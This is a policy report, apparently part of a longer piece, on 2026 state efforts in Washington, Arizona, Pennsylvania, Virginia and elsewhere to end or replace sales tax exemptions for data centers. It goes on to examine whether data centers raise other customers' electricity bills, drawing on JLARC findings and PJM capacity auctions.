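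The legislature targeted the tax break on replacement servers because they accounted for most of the savings. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Multiple Agency Fiscal Note Summary* (2026) attributes about 70% of companies' reported savings to them. An operator that buys $100 million of replacement servers now owes the state $6.5 million in tax and, at the average local rate, owes local governments another $2.1 million.

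SB 6231 also stopped data centers from extending the exemption by refurbishing their buildings. Under the old rules, a data center could install tax-free replacements for up to 12 years after it opened or finished a refurbishment. When that time ran out, an operator in a rural county could refurbish the building, get a new certificate and restart the period. State officials expected data centers whose time had expired in January 2026 to do this, mainly to replace servers. The law barred the state from issuing refurbishment certificates and canceled the rural ones already in use.

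A tax break for replacements is also a weaker way to attract construction, since the building already exists. Opponents told the House Finance Committee that the state could still lose business if tenants moved to data centers elsewhere, and that replacement work provides jobs after construction ends, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026). OPB's *Data center tax break close to getting zapped by Washington Legislature* (2026) reported that unionized electrical workers opposed the bill along with big technology companies.

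Ferguson wanted the money for the state budget. The state faced a $2.3 billion gap, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Steps toward a fairer tax system*, and the bill's stated purpose is to pay for essential services. At the House hearing, the sponsor, Senator Noel Frame, was the only person who testified for the bill, while 11 people testified against it. She said people had growing concerns about data centers but that this bill was only about tax policy.

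The House passed the bill 51 to 46, with eight Democrats voting no, according to the roll call in the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Notice of House Passage for Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6231*. The state expects to collect $63.1 million in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, and $706 million by 2035. Local governments should get another $20.2 million in the first year.

GeekWire (2026) reported that legislators defeated a separate bill on data centers' electricity rates and environmental effects in the same session, which favored the technology companies. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called the tax change a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy."

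SB 6231 does not grandfather replacement purchases, so it affects about 60 companies that were already using the exemption. Some of them argued that their certificates were contracts that the state would be breaking. A company in Virginia would probably have a stronger case because companies there sign a memorandum with the state.

### Ferguson's proposal to end the rest

On November 30, Ferguson announced that he wants to end the exemption for new data centers too (Santos (2026), in *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*). He plans to put the repeal in his 2027–2029 budget, which the legislature must approve. The repeal would make new data centers pay tax on their first servers and the labor to install them.

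This time Ferguson is presenting the repeal as part of a plan to regulate the industry. According to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026), the plan would make data centers pay the full cost of their power, meet stricter water standards and disclose how much power and water they use. It would also forbid public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.

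Ferguson expects the repeal to raise $25 million a year, much less than SB 6231. The lower figure makes sense because few new data centers are likely to qualify. The fiscal note for SB 6231 assumed that the state would issue only three certificates for new rural data centers by mid-2031, and one in the urban counties. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Notice of Introduction for Substitute Senate Bill 6231* estimated that an earlier version of the bill, which would have ended the exemptions more broadly, would raise $93.3 million in fiscal 2027. That is $30 million more than the version that passed, a difference close to Ferguson's estimate for the repeal.

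However, both estimates may be too low. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Front and Centered, an environmental justice group, found that data centers reported almost $200 million in tax breaks for 2025. The two changes would raise only about $108 million a year, even with the local revenue from SB 6231. The governor's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the difference.

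State Senator Drew MacEwen, a Republican, said the plan signals to businesses that they are not welcome, and that the state could find $25 million elsewhere. A coalition of more than 100 organizations said the plan "falls far short" and called for a construction moratorium, which Ferguson has not endorsed.

### Arizona's three-year freeze

Washington took part of its tax break away from existing data centers but kept it for new ones, while Arizona did the opposite. H.B. 4168, part of the state budget that Governor Katie Hobbs signed in June 2026, bars the Arizona Commerce Authority from accepting new applications for the sales tax exemption from July 1, 2026, through June 30, 2029. Data centers that already had certificates keep them, according to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026). Each exemption covers state and local tax for up to ten years.

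Companies had until June 30, about two weeks after Hobbs signed the budget, to submit a complete application. A company that met the deadline and qualified could buy servers tax-free until 2036. The freeze also covers renewals, according to ABC15's *Why Arizona has frozen state tax breaks for data centers* (2026). The program will start taking applications again in July 2029 unless the legislature votes to stop it.

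Hobbs, a Democrat, had asked for full repeal and for a fee on the water that data centers use. In May the Republican-controlled legislature passed its own budget, which kept the tax break, and she vetoed it. In the deal that followed, Republicans got what they most wanted, a state tax code that matches all of the federal tax cuts President Trump signed in 2025. Hobbs got a temporary freeze instead of a repeal, and no water fee. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) called the freeze the Democrats' biggest win in the budget.

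Arizona's freeze was a small part of the budget deal financially. It will save $57 million through 2029, while the tax cuts will cost $1.45 billion, according to Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium*. Arizona House Democrats' *Democrats Secure Historic 3-Year Freeze on Data Center Tax Giveaways* (2026) argued that data centers should not get special treatment while families struggle with the cost of living. But David Livingston, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, told ABC15 that he did not consider the freeze a significant policy change.

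Arizona's whole program costs $38 million a year, including the exemptions that some data centers keep. At that rate, it would cost $114 million over three years, so the freeze saves only half of what a complete repeal might.

Grandfathering explains the gap. In the first year of the freeze, almost all the companies buying tax-free equipment already have certificates, so the state collects nothing more from them. The savings come from companies that would have applied during the freeze, and grow only as those companies start buying servers. By contrast, Washington's law applied to existing data centers immediately, and the state expects it to raise more in 11 months than Arizona's freeze will save in three years.

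Arizona's estimate also assumes that some companies will build in the state without the tax break, because companies that build elsewhere will pay Arizona no sales tax.

### Maine's exclusion of new data centers

Maine's legislature excluded data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026 from the state's tax relief for business equipment. The change is a repeal, unlike Arizona's freeze, which has an end date. Existing data centers keep the relief. Because Maine had no large ones, this costs the state little, and the exclusion will bring in little new money at first. Its main effect is to prevent a cost that other states failed to predict. JGT2's planned data center in Jay would open too late to qualify for the relief.

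### Pennsylvania's votes for repeal

Pennsylvania exempts data center equipment from its 6% sales tax under a 2021 law. On June 25, 2026, the state House voted 197 to 5 to repeal the exemption, and the Senate added a repeal to another bill that afternoon (Hall, 2026, *Pa. House passes data center 'pause' along with Shapiro's plan*). Neither repeal became law because the two chambers never passed the same text, though news reports from that week can give the impression that the exemption was gone.

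The Pennsylvania House's repeal bill, HB 2198, dealt only with the data center exemption. The Senate put its repeal into HB 1667, a package that also eliminated a tax on electric bills and created a sales tax holiday for school supplies, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *State Senate advances tax relief package, rejects new business tax proposals*. The package also expanded the Educational Improvement Tax Credit, which rewards businesses for donating to scholarships and school programs. The Senate passed it 44 to 6. All six opponents said they supported ending the data center exemption but objected to other parts of the package, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy* (2026).

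The July budget left the exemption in place and only required data centers that use more than 10 MW to report their energy and water use (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*). The Senate still had not passed the House repeal when the legislature was finishing its session in October (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026, *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*). On November 2, the exemption was still in force and covered 16 data center locations (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026, *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption*). Supporters of the repeal will need a new bill in 2027.

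The exemption cost $41.1 million in fiscal 2025 and $114.8 million in fiscal 2026, and the state expects it to cost $517.2 million in fiscal 2031, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). If that forecast is right, delaying repeal will be expensive. A repeal that grandfathered existing sites would save much less at first than a full repeal, but it could prevent much of the projected increase.

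Each party blamed the other for the failure. State Senator Katie Muth, a Democrat who voted against the exemption in 2021, suspected that many legislators voted for repeal only to mention it in campaign mailers. Every House seat and half the Senate seats were up for election in November. The votes fit her explanation, since both parties could record their support for repeal without agreeing on a bill. However, the chambers also disagreed about the rest of the Senate's tax package, which would have been an obstacle even if every vote was sincere.

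Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, wanted to keep the exemption only for data centers that met certain standards. Under his plan, which the House passed a day before it voted for repeal, a data center would have to invest at least $250 million, create 50 well-paid permanent jobs and get 32% of its energy from clean sources in Pennsylvania by 2035. Repeal would remove companies' incentive to accept those terms.

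Representative Craig Williams, a Republican, doubted that the plan would work because he expected the largest companies to pay the 6% tax and ignore the standards. If he is right, the state would lose few data centers through repeal, but Shapiro would need mandatory rules to get the clean energy and jobs. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania called repeal "the bare minimum" because taxing servers does not by itself protect the environment or electricity customers.

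Shapiro said in July that he would look for ways to act without the legislature, but he did not say whether he would sign a repeal. Democrats who won Republican seats in November say regulating data centers will be a priority in 2027 (Rizzo, 2026, *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?*).

### Repeal attempts in Georgia, Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas

Georgia's SB 410 would have ended the sales tax exemption for future projects. The Senate passed it in March 2026. Senators proposed using the new revenue to cut income taxes, but House members wanted to use it to pay for a cap on property taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). Supporters also had to persuade Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican who had vetoed a repeal in 2024 because he thought it would undermine companies' investments.

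Grandfathering did not satisfy Kenny Mullins, who leads a group of construction unions in Georgia. He said that ending the program in 2027 would break a promise, because the law had set its expiration for 2032. Companies that had planned to apply between 2027 and 2032, and whose projects the state had never approved, would lose the exemption. They have a weaker claim than companies that have already built, but some may have bought land expecting the law to last.

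In October 2026, after Wisconsin's regular session had ended, four Republican legislators proposed repealing the state's data center tax exemption. The bill could not get a hearing without a special session, and Democrats called it a stunt, according to *Republicans Move To Repeal Data Center Tax Break They Once Championed* (Redman, 2026). The sponsors said they wanted to start a debate for the legislature that takes office in January, although two of the four are retiring. Redman reports that the exemption has already saved developers $1.5 billion, but this appears to be the Legislative Fiscal Bureau's projection for four planned data centers. The state could still collect some of that money if a repeal takes effect before the companies buy their servers.

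Michigan legislators began considering a bipartisan repeal of their data center tax exemption less than two years after they created it. *Texas leaders question data center tax breaks* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Texas legislators are reconsidering their state's exemption because it has cost far more than the state predicted. The Texas legislature's next regular session starts in January 2027.

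| State | Exemption created | Attempt to end it | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 2021 | Each chamber passed its own repeal | Exemption in force on November 2, 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Liber and colleagues |
| Georgia | 2018 | SB 410, for future projects | Passed the Senate; before the House on March 30, 2026 | Bloomberg Government |
| Wisconsin | 2023 | Bill proposed by four Republicans | No hearing possible in October 2026 without a special session | Redman |
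| Michigan | 2024 | Bipartisan repeal bill | Under consideration on March 30, 2026 | Bloomberg Government |
| Texas | By 2014 | Legislators reconsidering the exemption | No change reported by July 27, 2026 | Williams |

### Why some early supporters changed their minds

Several of the politicians now trying to end these tax breaks helped create them. Hobbs voted for Arizona's as a state senator in 2013. She still thinks that was right at the time and says the tax break worked, since Arizona now has about 98 data centers and another 86 planned or under construction. She argues that the industry no longer needs the help because it has already arrived. Representative Greg Vitali, who sponsored Pennsylvania's House repeal, pointed out that legislators were trying to slow data center construction while the state was still paying to encourage it.

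State Senator Matt Brass, the Republican who led Georgia's repeal effort, had voted for the exemption in 2018, when few people objected to it. Residents near his home later organized against Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus planned for more than 800 acres, and Brass said their opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue." He thinks the state should not subsidize projects that divide its communities, but he does not want to keep data centers out of Georgia and expects companies to keep building there without the tax break.

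Rising costs gave legislators another reason to reconsider the tax breaks. University of Georgia auditors estimated that Georgia's exemption, which legislators approved in 2018, cost $10 million in 2020 and would cost $625 million in the next fiscal year. Sponsors of repeal bills in several states say they would rather spend the money on schools or tax cuts for families, according to Pluribus News' *States reconsider data center tax breaks amid rising costs, local opposition*.

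## Virginia's decision to keep its exemption and tax electricity instead

Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data center companies $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. In 2026 the state Senate tried to end it eight years early, but the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep it. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and House Speaker Don Scott called the dispute "a civil war among Democrats." In June the two sides agreed to keep the exemption and temporarily tax the electricity that data centers use.

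### The budget standoff

In February, each chamber put its position in its version of the two-year state budget. The Senate's finance committee voted to end the exemption on January 1, 2027, and its leaders said they were "firm as concrete" on the date, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. SWVA Today reported that the committee expected the change to free up about $1.6 billion. Senator Louise Lucas, the committee's chair, argued that data centers provide very few permanent jobs for such a large tax break.

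The House plan kept the exemption but added conditions. Data centers would have had to remove on-site power plants that emit carbon dioxide by July 2027 and install cleaner backup generators by July 2031. They would also have had to meet clean energy targets ten years before Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, has to. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that the House plan "preserves the Exemption in name," which suggests its lawyers doubted that many companies could comply.

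The legislature adjourned in March without a budget. That month, Delegate Luke Torian, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, joined Lucas in saying that the industry should propose a contribution legislators could accept, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Tax Exemption Changes Still Holding Up Virginia Budget*. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, proposed $1.1 billion over two years. On June 16, the Senate committee discussed a $1.7 billion "impact fee" over the same period. Three days later, negotiators settled on the electricity tax, which can raise up to $1.2 billion in two years. That is at most $100 million more than the industry proposed, though the law firm Whiteford describes the tax as well above the proposal.

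On June 22, the House passed the budget 71 to 22 and the Senate passed it 23 to 16 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). Legislators accepted Spanberger's amendments on June 29, a day before the state's funding ran out.

### What the state promised companies

Spanberger and House Democrats argued that repealing the exemption would amount to breaking a contract, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). The contract is the memorandum of understanding that each data center operator signs with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), but it expressly allows the legislature to change the exemption.

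The Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Memorandum of Understanding*, in the standard form from June 2025, lets a company use the exemption until a "Sunset Date," which it defines by reference to the Virginia Code. It then provides that changes to the law, "including any change to the Sunset Date of the exemption," automatically amend the agreement. The state does not need the company's consent. (The form gives the current end date as June 30, 2025, ten years before the date in the law. This is apparently a typing error, and it probably has no effect because the law controls the date.)

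Under that wording, the Senate's plan would not have broken the agreement. The company promises to invest and create jobs, and it must repay its tax savings if it falls short. In return, it gets whatever exemption the law provides at the time. A company with a differently worded agreement might have a better case, but David Ramadan, a former delegate who teaches at George Mason University, said every memorandum carries the same warning. He called the argument about commitments mostly "spin" in WHRO's *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* (2026).

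The argument about the state's reputation is stronger because it does not depend on the contract. Curry Roberts, a former state secretary of economic development, told WHRO that doing only what is legal "may not be the right thing for the relationship." *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reports that companies typically consider costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site. A company that opened a data center in 2022 could reasonably have planned on tax-free servers until 2035, even though its agreement allowed the state to change the date.

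It is hard to tell how much business the state would have lost by ending the exemption. In May, Finance Secretary Mark Sickles told senators that Compass Datacenters, which has a large site in Northern Virginia, would move "all further investment outside of Virginia" because of the legislative and political environment. Compass took this position while the exemption was still in force and during the negotiations, when a threat to leave could help the industry. Tim Hamilton, an economist at the University of Richmond, expected that ending the exemption early would have little effect at first but could seriously damage the state's reputation across all industries in the long run.

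Spanberger also wanted to protect the AAA bond rating that Virginia has held since 1938. Lisa Washburn of Municipal Market Analytics, a research firm, said a single policy choice was unlikely to affect the rating immediately. She added that rating agencies would also consider the revenue gained by ending the exemption.

### How the electricity tax works

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used from July 1, 2026, through June 30, 2028. The tax covers sites with at least 1 MW of electrical capacity, except those that mainly provide internet access or communications services. Greenberg Traurig, in *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), interprets that exception as a sign that the tax mainly targets AI, but the definition of a data center also covers cloud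 storage and a bank's own servers.

Whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax. In a colocation center, this may be the landlord, and Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) advises companies to check whether their customer contracts let them pass the tax on. Companies that generate their own power owe the same rate, even on solar and wind. The State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, collects the tax. The law made the first payment due in September 2026, for electricity used since July 1.

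A data center that draws a constant 100 MW owes about $9.6 million a year before any refund:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 million kilowatt-hours

876 million × $0.011 = $9.6 million

If the company pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, the tax adds almost 14% to its bill.

The state can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax for its general fund. At $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, data centers would reach that cap by using about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant load of about 6,200 MW. News From The States' *Virginia has a new two-year budget* (2026) cites JLARC's figure of about 5,050 MW for the industry's demand in 2024. At that load, the tax would raise about $487 million a year. Demand has probably grown a good deal since then, but the 5,050 MW figure comes from forecasts of peak load, which is higher than average use. Spanberger's office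 says the tax will generate the full $600 million a year, so the budget could fall short if data centers use less power than expected.

If the tax raises more than $600 million, the commission deducts its administrative costs from the excess and refunds the rest the following year, in proportion to what each operator paid. If data centers used 70 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, they would pay $770 million and the state would return about $170 million. The 100 MW site would get back $2.1 million, which would reduce its tax to $7.5 million.

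Once the industry reaches the cap, a new data center adds nothing to the state's revenue from this tax and lowers what the others pay. The exemption has no limit, so a new data center still increases the revenue the state gives up. Greenberg Traurig concluded from the cap that legislators wanted to balance the budget, not discourage data centers, since states do not usually cap taxes on things they want people to use less, such as cigarettes. Each company still has some reason to save electricity because its share of the total depends on how much it uses.

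Spanberger said the tax would ensure that the industry "does not drive up costs for Virginia families." But the money goes to the general fund, so the tax does not directly lower anyone's electricity bill.

### How the tax compares with the exemption

At Loudoun County's 6% sales tax rate, the exemption saves a company $60 million on $1 billion of servers. A site that draws a constant 100 MW would take more than six years to pay that much in electricity tax, and the tax lasts only two years. But for any one company, the comparison depends mostly on when it buys its servers. The examples below use the same 6% rate and assume no refunds of the electricity tax.

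| 100 MW data center | Sales tax owed by June 2028 if the exemption had ended in January 2027 | Electricity tax owed by June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| New site that buys $1 billion of servers in 2027 and runs at full load from January 2028 | $60 million | $4.8 million |
| Existing site that replaces $200 million of servers a year | $18 million | $19.3 million |
| Existing site that buys no servers before July 2028 | $0 | $19.3 million |

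Repeal would have been most expensive for companies still filling their buildings with servers, while the electricity tax is most expensive for companies whose data centers are already running. JLARC found that a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a company that starts construction in 2027 may owe very little before the tax expires.

This makes the tax less likely than repeal to drive away new projects. But it raises costs for companies that have already built in Virginia, which Spanberger and the House said they wanted to avoid. Josh Levi, who leads the Data Center Coalition, said the tax would "tarnish Virginia's reputation as a reliable partner." The tax also applies to companies that do not use the exemption, about a tenth of the industry, according to JLARC.

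State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and $1.35 billion in fiscal 2028, Andrews reported. If the tax raises the full $1.2 billion over those two years, the state will recover about 45% of that cost. The tax then ends unless legislators renew it. Staff expect the exemption's cost to reach as much as $1.79 billion by fiscal 2032.

### Water, noise and reporting rules

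The final budget dropped the House's plan to tie the exemption to clean energy, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy research group. It did add rules on water and noise.

By July 2027, the state's Department of Environmental Quality must identify areas where using drinking water to cool data centers could threaten local supplies. Before 2032, data centers in those areas, or in the groundwater management area east of Interstate 95, must show that they have minimized the water they use for cooling. They can do this with air cooling, recycled water or closed-loop systems, which reuse the same water but need more energy.

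The version legislators passed on June 22 did not allow evaporative cooling in the scarcity areas. One of Spanberger's amendments allowed it in combination with another approved method. Senator Richard Stuart, a Republican who helped negotiate the budget, objected that water lost to evaporation is not conserved. Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat, wanted specific limits, because the amended rule only requires a company to convince the department that it has minimized its use.

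The department has until 2029 to determine how quiet a data center can be. That level becomes the industry standard in 2030, with fines of $32,500 a day for violations. The budget also requires the state to collect more information on the industry for legislators to review, including electric service agreements, water use and permits for generators.

Victoria Higgins of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network Action Fund said the budget offered "more studies instead of solutions." Several of the requirements do start with a study, and the electricity tax will expire before the noise standard takes effect. But companies can't avoid the rules by giving up the exemption and paying sales tax, as they could have done with the House's conditions.

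### JLARC's options from 2024

JLARC had given legislators three main options for the exemption in 2024:

- **Extend it** beyond 2035 to keep the industry growing. Because companies plan so far ahead, JLARC said the legislature would have to do this well before 2035 to influence where they build.
- **Let it expire** in 2035 to slow the industry's growth, if legislators decide that its effects on energy outweigh its economic benefits. JLARC thought that ending it only in Northern Virginia would do less to limit electricity demand, because data centers are also spreading to other parts of the state.
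- **Modify it** by ending the full exemption in 2035 or earlier and offering a partial one until 2050. Most of the economic benefit comes during construction, so JLARC reasoned that a smaller tax break in later years would better match what the state gets in return.

JLARC added that the state could extend the exemption with conditions, such as requirements on energy or on data centers near homes. The House's plan did this. The Senate's plan went further than letting the exemption expire. It would have ended the exemption in 2027, with no partial exemption to replace it.

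The compromise adopts none of the three. The exemption still expires in 2035 for most companies, as it would have if the legislature had done nothing. For two years, however, the electricity tax has much the same effect as a partial exemption, because companies keep the tax break but return some of its value. The tax is also consistent with JLARC's reasoning about timing, since most of the money comes from data centers that are already running. The main difference is that companies would know what tax to expect for decades under a partial exemption until 2050, but under the compromise they do not know what will replace the electricity tax in July 2028.

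### The joint subcommittee's review

The budget directed the Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy, which has six members from each chamber, to consider what to do next. Its members elected Torian as chair and Lucas as vice chair; the two had been on opposite sides of the budget dispute. According to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*, the assignment includes studying other states' incentives and moratoriums and recommending ways for Virginia to raise revenue directly from data centers.

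At the first meeting, on August 19, staff estimated that the industry had generated roughly $1.7 billion in taxes for the state and $3.6 billion for local governments over five years, according to WTVR (2026). The state's share averages about $340 million a year, while companies saved $1.9 billion in state and local tax in fiscal 2025. Local governments get most of the tax revenue from data centers, so they have more reason than the state to want the industry to keep growing.

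VEDP's president, Jason El-Koubi, told members that 23 of the 36 states with such an exemption require new jobs in return. He also said an operator needs only one agreement per city or county, however many data centers it runs there. A company that has created the required 50 jobs in Loudoun County can therefore add tax-free buildings there without creating 50 more jobs for each one.

Torian still opposed ending the exemption early. Lucas said she did not "intend to back down" and asked for at least three more meetings, although the budget required only one more. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition compared the exemption to the one Virginia gives manufacturers.

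On November 9, JLARC staff presented a new estimate that the exemption had returned 22 cents in state tax revenue for every dollar companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The subcommittee's recommendations are due by December 15, 2026, and none had been reported by early December. Roem, who has proposed repeal in each of the past four years, plans to do so again in the 2027 session.

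## Whether data centers raise other customers' electricity bills

Officials who pause data centers or their tax breaks most often say they want to protect other customers' electricity bills. The evidence for this concern is strongest in PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Expected demand from data centers there has added billions of dollars a year to the cost of keeping power plants available. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and in some states data centers may have lowered other customers' rates before 2025.

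### How the same grid upgrade can raise or lower bills

Electricity bills cover the cost of generating power, carrying it long distances on high-voltage transmission lines, and distributing it locally. Much of this cost stays the same however much electricity customers use, and a large new customer helps pay it. Other customers benefit if the new one pays more than it costs to serve, and lose if it pays less.

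Suppose a utility has $600 million in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It charges every customer 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover these costs, so a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays $60. A developer then plans a data center that would use 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant load of about 230 MW. The utility builds new lines to serve it, which cost $60 million a year.

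| What the data center does | Calculation | Household's monthly share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the power it asked for | $660 million ÷ 12 billion kWh | $55.00 | −$5.00 |
| Uses a quarter of it | $660 million ÷ 10.5 billion kWh | $62.86 | +$2.86 |
| Uses all of it at a discount rate of 2 cents | ($660 million − $40 million) ÷ 10 billion kWh | $62.00 | +$2.00 |
| Never opens and pays nothing | $660 million ÷ 10 billion kWh | $66.00 | +$6.00 |
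| Never opens but owes 85% of its expected payment | ($660 million − $93.5 million) ÷ 10 billion kWh | $56.65 | −$3.35 |

At the standard rate, households break even when the data center uses half the power it requested. If the lines cost more than $120 million a year, households would pay more even if the data center used all the power it requested.

Mark Gribbin, who led JLARC's 2024 study, similarly explained why Virginia's experience could change. In the past, a large new customer covered part of the cost of existing plants, so others paid less. But if the state needs "a new gas plant every year and a half" that it would not otherwise build, everyone shares a much larger fixed cost, he said in Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024).

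### JLARC's findings for Virginia

JLARC hired a consultant to calculate independently how Dominion Energy should divide its costs among customers. The consultant assigned 26% of generation costs to the customer class that includes most data centers, the same share that Dominion used. The consultant assigned 18% of transmission costs to that class and 53% to households, while Dominion assigned 16% and 55%. JLARC considered these differences small and concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of their service.

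JLARC still expected data center growth to raise other customers' bills. In 2023 a typical Dominion household paid $90 a month for generation and transmission. JLARC estimated that data center growth would add $14 to $37 a month by 2040, in 2024 dollars. The low figure assumes that the state meets only half of the forecast demand, and the high figure assumes that the state meets all of the demand and also follows its clean energy law. JLARC thought building enough plants and lines for the high case would be very difficult. However, both figures leave out many transmission projects within Dominion's area.

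The estimates assume that regulators keep updating each customer class's share of the costs as data centers grow. Under these estimates, households would pay more even though data centers would take on a growing share of the total.

### New lines and abandoned projects

Local distribution lines account for little of the effect on other customers' bills. Most large data centers connect directly to the transmission system through their own substations, and Dominion's contracts require payments that cover the cost of building those substations.

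Transmission lines are harder to assign to one customer because they often serve a whole region. Utilities in seven PJM states charged ratepayers $4.3 billion in 2024 for lines built to connect data centers, according to an analysis cited in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University literature review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) funded partly by Google's charitable arm. Critics say utilities describe such lines as general reliability upgrades to spread the cost. Under Dominion's allocation, households would pay more than half the cost of a line charged to all customers, even one built for a single data center.

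Confidential contracts can also shift costs. If a utility discounts a data center's rate below the cost of serving it, other customers may have to make up the difference. Regulators find this hard to check, partly because estimating the cost of serving one customer requires judgment.

Utilities recover the cost of plants and lines over 20 to 40 years, so other customers can also end up paying for equipment that a data center no longer needs or never used. JLARC was particularly concerned that the industry is concentrated in a few large companies, so one company's decision to drop an AI product could sharply reduce demand. AEP Ohio, a utility, proposed making data centers above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the energy they expected to need for at least 12 years, even if they used less. The last row of the table above shows how such a rule protects households, but a 12-year commitment would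 end well before customers finished paying for a line.

Small electric cooperatives face a more immediate danger because they buy power on the PJM market and resell it to data centers. If a data center did not pay, the cooperative's other members would owe the money. One cooperative estimated that 4,000 MW of planned data centers could lead to power bills of $20 million to $40 million a week. The weekly bill could exceed $100 million in a severe winter storm.

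### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM requires power suppliers to pay for "capacity," a commitment by power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM sets the price in auctions held up to three years ahead. All plants in an area receive the same price, including those built decades ago, so when supply is short, a little extra demand can raise the cost of all the capacity suppliers buy.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by calculating each auction's result without their demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, compiles the prices and most of the estimates below. The figure for 2028–29 is derived from the monitor's early estimate that data centers were responsible for 38% of that auction's cost.

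| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Increase in total cost due to data centers | Increase in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 174% | 1.7% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 66% | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | About 60% | Not reported |

Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the added cost at $23.1 billion for the three years that began in June 2025. The company's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the July 2026 auction added another $6.3 billion. Data centers accounted for 46% of the cost of the four auctions.

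The falling percentages reflect a price cap that has applied since the auction for 2026. Without the cap, data centers would have increased the total cost by 278% for that year and 283% for the next. Pennsylvania's governor, who negotiated the cap, estimates that it will save customers $45 billion over four years.

If a household is responsible for 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand, its share of capacity costs would be about $2 a month at the 2024 price and $24 at the 2028 price. If data centers account for 38% of the later cost, they add about $9 a month. More than half of the increase would then have other causes, such as a change in how much capacity PJM credits to each plant, although these figures leave out part of the data centers' effect because of the cap.

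PJM (2026) cautions that the latest auction's $16.4 billion total overstates what customers will pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. New Jersey's customers have little of this protection from auction prices. Their average bills rose 17% to 20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute part of the increase to capacity prices.

Customers are also paying for data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that in the auction for 2027, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers was for sites not yet built. PJM's forecasts of demand from large new users have been too low in some areas and too high in others. In the summer of 2025, these users used 14% more power than expected in northern Illinois and 12% more in Dominion's area, but in three other areas none of the expected demand appeared.

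### Why high prices have not ended the shortage

The July 2026 auction brought in only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine, even though high capacity prices should encourage companies to build power plants. A data center can open within two or three years, while new gas projects in PJM have taken 7.4 years on average just to get through the connection process. Gas turbines are also scarce, and by some estimates, a new gas plant costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, more than twice the cost of plants due to open in 2026 and 2027.

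Besides raising prices, the shortage makes blackouts more likely. PJM aims for 20% more capacity than it expects to need at peak demand, which should limit power cuts caused by supply shortages to about one every ten years. The auction for 2027 secured a margin of only 14.4%, which PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes to surging data center demand and supply chain problems. The next auction fell short by about the same amount. PJM projects the gap could reach 50 to 60 gigawatts within a decade.

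### A forecast for Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, but its wholesale electricity prices rise steeply when supply is tight. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centers they had announced in the state, which would use up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or $16.40 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would account for 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission would account for the rest.

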